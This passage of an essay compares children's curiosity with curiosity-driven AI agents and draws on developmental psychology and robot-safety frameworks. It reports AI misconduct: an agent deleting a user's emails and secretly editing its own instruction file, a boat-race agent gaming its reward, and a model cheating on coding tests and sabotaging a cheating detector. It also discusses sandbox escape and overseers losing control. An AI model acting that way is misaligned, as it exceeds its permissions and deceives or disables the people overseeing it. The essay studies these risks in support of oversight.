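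Their examples involve OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent. In one reported case, the agent was working through a person's inbox when its working memory filled up and it lost the instruction to ask before acting. It began to delete emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In another, the agent set up a nightly job that added instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks. The inbox agent was pursuing its assigned task and exceeded its limits because it had forgotten them, which is a simpler failure than excessive curiosity. The second case doesn't show excessive curiosity either.

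Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. They point out that OpenClaw's public collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days, and that an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. This shows that security failed to keep up with growth in one case, but it doesn't show that the failure was unavoidable.

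The argument from novelty is also weaker than it seems, because the operator needs to predict only the agent's effects outside the sandbox. A strong chess program makes moves that its programmers can't predict, but they know it will only move pieces on the board. Likewise, an agent in a disposable copy of the library can write code that nobody foresaw, while the operator knows that none of it will reach users without approval. Sheth and colleagues themselves recommend such measures, including sandboxes, exploration that stays close to behaviour already known to be safe, and a limit on how much each new product may differ from the last. They say they don't want to restrict open-ended research broadly.

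Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a simple test for bounded exploration, in which a simulated agent must discover as many new behaviours as it can without ever crashing into a wall. Most exploring agents learn what to avoid by doing it at least once. The maintenance agent can't learn to avoid wiping the live database by wiping it, so it would need to rule out some experiments in advance.

Others argue that limited forms of curiosity are worth having. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) distinguish the synthetic intrinsic motivation that engineers already build, a bonus for exploring or learning, from an authentic interest in a task. They expect the synthetic kind to help language-model agents find several ways to solve a problem. An agent with authentic interest might pick tasks that it enjoys but that are useless to anyone else, and it might escape human control.

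Bounded exploration is probably useful, but synthetic motivation isn't safe merely because it is synthetic. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to win a boat race and earned rewards for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without ever finishing a lap, and it didn't need to enjoy this to keep doing it. People have to build the bounds into how they set up the work, so some roboticists want a human-supplied purpose to limit what robots learn in open-ended learning.

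If the maintenance agent explores only in a disposable copy of the library, it will never find the faults that appear only under real traffic. When it suspects such a fault, it can describe the experiment it wants to run on the live library and wait for an answer.

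## Why children's self-chosen goals are mostly acceptable, and whether the reason carries over to machines

Adults let children choose much of what they do, and the results are usually fine. This suggests an argument for giving machines the same drives:

1. Children choose many of their goals by intrinsic signals, such as novelty and learning progress.
2. Other people find most of these goals acceptable.
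3. The goals are acceptable because of the signals.
4. The same signals would have the same effect in an AI.

If all four premises hold, an AI with a child's curiosity would mostly choose goals people can accept. The experiments on learning progress support the first premise, at least for harmless games, but the other three are more doubtful.

Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, also compares children with AI. Parents have always had to create intelligent, autonomous beings who share their values but can also change or reject them, which makes every child a kind of alignment problem. Gopnik credits caregivers, rather than curiosity, with solving this problem. They pass on the values of earlier generations and give children a protected place to experiment.

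A fuller version of this rival explanation is that children's goals are mostly acceptable because children are weak and slow, are supervised by adults, care about other people, and gradually adopt other people's goals. If so, building only children's curiosity into a machine would leave out the conditions that make their goals acceptable.

### What toddlers do when they can

Toddlers' goals are less acceptable than the argument suggests. According to research cited in *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016), hitting, biting and kicking become more common in the first half of the second year and then decline over several years. Toddlers also climb on furniture, empty containers onto the floor and head for staircases.

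Adults make many of these goals acceptable by arranging the house. Baby gates block the stairs, and locks keep children out of cupboards of dangerous or messy things. The stakes are also low. A toddler who empties a container out of curiosity may waste some pet food, but an agent with the same curiosity could delete the contents of a database. The second premise is therefore true mainly of children in places that adults have prepared for them.

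When preparation fails, parents can usually step in. They can often see where a toddler is going and get there first. Young children comply with only about 60% of parents' interventions, but as Dahl notes, a parent can nearly always stop a child by picking the child up. The agent that maintains the software library is much harder to stop. If it issues ten commands a second, it will issue a hundred in the ten seconds its operator takes to read a warning.

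Hitting is harder to prevent, because a child can do it whenever someone is nearby. A child who falls off a couch has a reason to be more careful next time, but hitting a brother doesn't hurt the child who does it, so the child depends on other people to show that it was wrong.

Dahl therefore expected mothers to be especially firm about hitting, and filmed 26 American families at home for two and a half hours at a time, when the children were 14, 19 and 24 months old. When children hurt someone, mothers used more physical intervention and direct commands, and less distraction and compromise, than when children made a mess or put themselves in danger. The children complied most readily and protested least when their mothers stopped them from hurting someone. The study shows that these mothers stepped in rather than relying on children's curiosity to steer them away from hitting, though it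 doesn't show that firmness causes hitting to decline.

Almost every harm an AI agent causes is like a child hitting someone. When the maintenance agent crashes the library, it harms the users but feels nothing itself, so, like the child, it depends on other people to show it that this was wrong.

Dahl cites findings that by about age three, children judge harming others to be wrong and think that this rule, unlike rules about tidiness, applies everywhere. A defender of the third premise could reply that children stop hitting because they get bored with it. Boredom could explain why a child stops, since novelty fades and repeated hitting or biting teaches the child little, but it doesn't explain why the child thinks other people shouldn't hit either.

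Children also seem to care about other people from an early age. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that 22 of 24 toddlers aged 18 months helped an adult at least once, for example by handing back a dropped object the adult couldn't reach. Nobody rewarded or praised them. Other people's feelings can affect what infants avoid, though not reliably. *Parent to Offspring Fear Transmission via Modeling in Early Life* reviews experiments in which parents acted frightened or calm around something new. In 11 of the 21 studies that measured avoidance, infants avoided the new thing more after seeing fear.

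### Curiosity depends on the home

The third premise also implies that children's curiosity works by itself. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, argues instead that a long, protected childhood allows people to explore widely before they have to achieve practical goals. If so, children in less secure homes might explore differently.

Some evidence links how children explore to how predictable their lives have been. *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration* gave children a game in which one option gave more information than the other. Children who reported more unpredictable childhoods chose the informative option less often, both in the first study (p = 0.04) and in a replication (p < 0.001).

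*Family context, directed and random exploration profiles, and child socioemotional functioning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 243 American families, most of which received public assistance. The children, who were nearly seven on average, looked for cherries in three trees. One tree had them 70% of the time, and after 60 turns the best tree changed without warning. A statistical model separated children who tested uncertain options systematically from those who switched haphazardly. Children from families with greater economic hardship were more likely to be in the haphazard group. Teachers reported the most attention problems in that group, along with more aggression and defiance.

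Both studies are correlational, so other differences between the families may explain the results. They are still some evidence against the idea that curiosity produces good conduct wherever a child grows up.

### Teaching narrows the search

Experiments give stronger evidence that adults influence what children explore. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes, with a tube that squeaked, a hidden button that turned on a light, a pad that played notes and a hidden mirror. An adult taught some children about the squeaker. A second group saw the same lesson, but the adult broke off and left. A third group saw an adult apparently find the squeak by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. All the children then played alone.

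| What the child saw | Time spent playing | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete lesson | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| An interrupted lesson | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| An accidental discovery | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| No demonstration | 206 seconds | 6.2 | 1.2 |

The light, the notes and the mirror were equally new to all four groups, so a count of past visits can't explain the difference. Bonawitz and colleagues attribute it to what children infer from a teacher. Suppose a child thinks there is an even chance that the squeaker is the toy's only trick. The child also expects that a helpful adult who knew of other tricks would show only the squeaker one time in ten. After the lesson, the probability that the squeaker is the only trick rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. An accidental discovery gives no evidence about the rest of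 the toy, so the probability stays at 50%.

In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after watching the adult teach another adult. This fits the explanation, because a lesson for another child probably contains what the listener needs too, while a lesson for an adult may not.

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, partly replicated these results with 148 Hungarian preschoolers. Children who had watched a lesson again tried fewer kinds of action (4.4, against 5.8 to 6.2 in the other experimental groups), but they played for about as long. They also found fewer of the toy's other functions, although this difference was not significant after correction for two tests. In one of the other groups, each child found a function alone before the adult said, "This is how this toy can be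 played with!" These children spent about as much time on that function as the children who had watched a lesson (53% against 52%), but they tried nearly as many actions as children who were taught nothing. An adult can apparently draw a child's attention to one function without limiting what else the child tries, as long as the child finds that function first.

The experiments are compatible with the first premise, since a child who expects to learn nothing more has less reason to explore. But what the child expects to learn depends on other people. An engineer who gave a machine the same signal without the ability to interpret a teacher would get different behaviour. Teaching alone also doesn't ensure safety. The children failed to discover a light and a mirror, which were harmless, but a lesson on one safe function would not warn a child about a dangerous one.

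*Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* notes that teaching is rare in hunter-gatherer societies after infancy, perhaps because children there need to be flexible and independent. So if children everywhere come to choose acceptable goals, formal instruction can't be the main reason.

### From obedience to agreement

A child who behaves well only while a parent is watching hasn't adopted the parent's goal. In self-determination theory, Ryan and Deci describe internalisation as a matter of degree, with four forms of motivation between obedience and full agreement. The table illustrates each form with a girl who wants to knock down her brother's tower but leaves it alone.

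| Form of motivation | Her reason |
|---|---|
| External regulation | Her father will punish her |
| Introjection | She would feel guilty |
| Identification | She thinks it matters, because her brother worked hard on it |
| Integration | Being considerate fits with her other values and the person she wants to be |

People don't have to pass through these forms in order. All four are extrinsic, because leaving the tower alone isn't fun in itself. This is a serious problem for the third premise, because much of what makes a child's goals acceptable to others seems to come from extrinsic motivation that the child has made their own, and most curiosity-driven machines copy only the intrinsic kind.

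Internalisation depends on the same needs as intrinsic motivation. Relatedness matters because children are more willing to adopt the goals of people they feel close to. They also need competence, because it is hard to adopt a rule they can't understand or follow. Without some autonomy, a child may feel guilty about breaking a rule but never come to agree with it.

In 1994, Deci and three colleagues tested ways of supporting these needs by giving students a boring task, watching for dots of light on a screen. They gave some students a reason for doing it, admitted to some that it was dull, and varied how much pressure their wording implied. Students who received more of this support were more likely to continue later, when they were free to stop. Among these students, those who continued for longer also felt better about the task. Among students with little support, those who continued for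 longer felt worse about it, as if they were forcing themselves.

A child's relationship with a parent may matter more than how firm the parent is. *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* (Herbert, Kim and Kochanska, 2025) observed 102 families when the children were four and a half, including while parents asked them to tidy up or leave attractive objects alone. At eight, the children reported how much they trusted each parent. When the children were ten and twelve, the researchers measured how helpful they were, how they responded to their parents and how far they accepted adult values. More forceful control at four and a half predicted worse results only among children who trusted the parent less. A second study, of 200 families, found the same pattern for mothers but not for fathers.

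The findings suggest that the same pressure can have different effects depending on what the child thinks of the person applying it. They don't prove that trust protects children, because the researchers didn't assign anyone a level of trust. They also don't justify harsh treatment, because these families volunteered and faced few serious risks.

### Paying children to draw

Rewards are another form of pressure, and they can weaken a motive that is already there. In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a certificate with a gold seal and ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. When the pens were put out again during classroom free play one to two weeks later, the children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about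 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had received a surprise.

One explanation is that a reward changes people's beliefs about why they are acting. Morris and colleagues call this explanation controversial but increasingly well supported. A child who has drawn for a certificate may come to see drawing as something one does for certificates. This would also explain why the surprise reward did no harm, since those children had already finished drawing when they heard about it.

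Psychologists have argued for decades over how far the result extends. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined about a hundred experiments and concluded that rewards don't generally reduce intrinsic motivation. Five years later, Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that expected, tangible rewards usually do. Praise tended to increase interest, though less clearly in children than in students. In 2001, Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko replied that rewards can increase interest in dull tasks, but accepted that tangible rewards can reduce interest in enjoyable tasks when the rewards are expected and depend only loosely on performance. The two sides therefore disagree much more about rewards in general than about cases like the drawing experiment.

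Rewards may also undermine kindness. In 2008, Warneken and Tomasello reported that 20-month-olds who had received a small toy for helping an adult later helped less than those who had received praise or nothing. If rewards can weaken a child's concern for others, parents can't make a child's goals acceptable just by rewarding good behaviour.

### What corresponds in a machine

The usual formulas for curiosity don't reproduce the loss of interest in drawing among children who were promised a certificate. If an agent has drawn 25 times, its novelty bonus is 1/√25, or 0.2, whether or not an engineer also rewarded it for drawing, and the bonus is still 0.2 when those rewards stop. The children behaved as if their bonus had fallen, so copying human intrinsic motivation faithfully would require a model of how people interpret rewards.

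Language models may come closer to this. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding exercises also began to misbehave elsewhere, such as by sabotaging a tool meant to detect cheating. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Similar rewards therefore led to different behaviour, depending on how the instructions described the cheating. This resembles how children respond to rewards, although it doesn't show that the model needs autonomy or that it felt guilty in one case and not the other.

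External regulation is the easiest form of motivation to reproduce. An agent that avoids the live database only because a monitor would block it is like the girl who fears her father. Training may lead an agent to keep avoiding the database even after the engineers remove the monitor. But the avoidance could be a habit, or the agent may have learned to avoid the database only in situations that look like training.

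One way psychologists deal with a similar difficulty in children is to ask how a child behaves when unsupervised. *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* asked mothers, among other things, whether their child rarely repeats something forbidden even when no adult is present. An operator could test the maintenance agent the same way, in a copy of the library that appears to be unmonitored.

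The operator could also test whether the agent has adopted the reason for a rule. Suppose the operator forbids restarting the server during the day because customers are using it. An agent that has adopted this reason should also avoid running a heavy test at noon, since that would slow the server for customers, even though the rule doesn't mention tests. On a holiday with no customers, it should ask whether it may restart the server at noon. An agent that has learned only the rule would run the test and never ask about the holiday. Passing both checks would show that the agent uses the reason in choosing its goals, which is what the operator needs, even if nobody can tell whether the agent cares about the customers.

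Relatedness has no obvious counterpart in machines. Engineers can reward an agent for people's approval, but approval then becomes just another external reward. *Human attachment as a multi-dimensional control system* simulates a child and a caregiver who each balance staying close against exploring. When a setting called avoidance is 0.1, the two stay together and explore little. At 0.5, the child explores and returns from time to time, and at 0.9 the two mostly move independently. A similar balance could make an agent check in with its operator regularly. But the balance controls only how far the simulated child goes from the caregiver, not what the child does there.

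### A helper that suggests goals

Some engineers have tried to add a teacher to an agent that sets its own goals. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) warn in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* that an agent deciding everything without regard for people's needs would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They want agents that learn as children do in guided play, where a child explores and an adult occasionally steps in. A teacher could influence which goals the agent can represent or how it picks among them, and leave the rest to the agent.

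Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Explore*, built a simple version. Their simulated robot arm arranges five blocks, and a goal states which blocks should be close together and which should be on top of others. About 70,000 arrangements are physically possible. The helper is a program with a map of the arrangements and a list of those the robot has already discovered. Training works as follows:

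1. The robot moves at random until it has discovered some easy arrangements.
2. In most episodes, it practises an arrangement that it has already discovered.
3. Occasionally, the helper proposes a known arrangement that is one move away from an unknown one. If the robot succeeds, the helper proposes the unknown one.
4. If the robot fails at the unknown arrangement, it stores the pair. In half of its later episodes without the helper, it rehearses a stored pair.

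Without help, the robot never learned to build towers of four or five blocks. With help in 0.2% of episodes, it learned every kind of arrangement the researchers tested. With help in 20% of episodes, it learned faster, and the helper ran out of suggestions after about 30% of the training. A robot that chose goals by learning progress did better than one that chose at random from those it had discovered, but it still couldn't master everything. Each result comes from five runs.

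This is good evidence that a few suggestions can take an agent beyond what its own signals would lead it to try. The helper succeeds where learning progress fails because it can suggest goals the robot has never reached. But as in the learning-progress experiments, none of the goals could hurt anyone.

Akakzia and colleagues call the rehearsal of stored pairs "internalisation". It clearly helped, since robots that had help in 0.2% of episodes struggled without rehearsal. But the robot rehearses whatever the helper proposed, regardless of why. A maintenance agent built this way would also practise guessing a colleague's password if a helper suggested it.

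The broader plan by Sigaud and colleagues has a similar gap. It lists 19 properties that matter for teachable agents, such as learning by observation, recognising when someone is teaching and modelling what the teacher believes. It doesn't list the ability to refuse a goal because it would harm someone. The omission is understandable in a plan for better learning, but a child's teachers spend a lot of time teaching this ability.

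Sigaud and colleagues describe how parents talk children through difficult tasks, and how children later talk themselves through similar tasks, first aloud and then silently. A similar practice might help with agents. An operator who already has a language-model agent record a reason for each subgoal could also have it answer a question such as "Who uses this, and what would they lose?" The agent could answer badly or dishonestly, but the operator would at least have an answer to check.

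### Giving curiosity a purpose

Another approach is to limit exploration to what a person wants from the machine. In 2024, Gianluca Baldassarre and colleagues proposed a hierarchy with purposes at the top, then desires, then goals. A purpose is what the user wants, such as a tidy table. A desire is the robot's own representation of that purpose, which it uses to find specific goals in its surroundings, such as putting a particular cup on a particular shelf. Curiosity still helps the robot discover skills, but the desire directs exploration towards skills that are useful for tidying.

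This would stop the maintenance agent from studying random identifiers all week, since they have nothing to do with reliability. But the robot's representation of the purpose can still differ from what the user meant, so that it learns to clear tables by sweeping everything onto the floor. A purpose also limits the subject of exploration much more than the methods, so the maintenance agent could still seek administrator rights.

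Van Lier and colleagues point out that building a robot for one purpose limits where it works, but that nobody can fully anticipate what it will learn there. They therefore ask what would make the mistakes that this limit doesn't prevent tolerable.

### The playground

Van Lier and colleagues argue that full alignment is impossible because people disagree about which values a machine should follow and who should choose them, values change, and engineers may be unable to express them completely. They compare the designer's task to building a playground. Some child will eventually fall, but the builder can limit the height of the equipment, put something soft underneath and warn parents to stay close.

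On this view, misalignment is acceptable if the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions meets three conditions:

- **Limited:** There are credible limits to the harm, taking into account how likely, severe and reversible it is and how many people it could affect.
- **Justified:** The people responsible can defend the risk publicly, including who bears it and who can get protection or compensation.
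- **Modifiable:** People can revise the assessment when circumstances change. Hotter summers, for instance, have made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how likely the accident is, how much damage it would do, and how easily someone could repair that damage. The operator could let the maintenance agent break a disposable copy of the library every day, but could not accept even a small chance that it would erase the only backup.

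The framework has four stages for introducing a robot. Developers first test what it can do and make sure that its appearance doesn't mislead people about its abilities. Experts then decide where it may work and what precautions that place needs. Next, an organisation such as a museum or hospital uses the robot under supervision and rules out behaviour that turns out to be harmful or unhelpful. Private users may have it only after that, within the limits set by the earlier stages. If a test goes badly, the robot returns to an earlier stage or people stop using it.

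This approach reproduces more of what protects children than a curiosity bonus does. It provides a prepared environment, supervision and gradually increasing freedom, and it doesn't require the machine to have good values. Van Lier and colleagues also compare robots with animals, which people live with safely because they know roughly what a dog, for example, can and can't do, even if they can't predict its next move.

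Van Lier and colleagues propose this approach but report no trials of it. They also leave open how it would apply to systems built on language models, which fit both comparisons less well. A dog's physical limits are easy to see, but a coding agent's limits depend on its passwords, its tools and the flaws in the software around it, which the agent may understand better than its operator does.

The playground analogy gets weaker as the agent becomes more capable. A builder can choose a safe height for a climbing frame because adults know how children climb and how badly they fall. If the agent can find ways out of its sandbox that nobody has thought of, the operator can't put a credible limit on the harm. The second and third conditions also become harder to meet, because the operator can't defend or revise a risk it doesn't understand. Van Lier and colleagues require that people can still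 intervene effectively and shut the system down, but this is hardest to guarantee for an agent that outperforms its overseers.

Care has the same limitation. Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025) describe it as inherently asymmetrical, because the carer has resources that the other person lacks. Parents lose this advantage as their children grow up, but by then the children have usually spent years adopting other people's goals, and they live among about equally capable adults who can restrain them. An agent could overtake its operator after a single upgrade, without either safeguard.

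An operator doesn't have to be better than the agent at everything to oversee it. An operator who writes worse code can still withhold the password to the live database, just as a parent who can't climb a fence can lock the gate. But this works only if the operator knows which routes the agent could take. After each upgrade, the operator should therefore withdraw the agent's permissions, return it to the first stage, and find out again what it can do. If the operator can no longer tell what the agent can do, the agent shouldn't get the permissions back.
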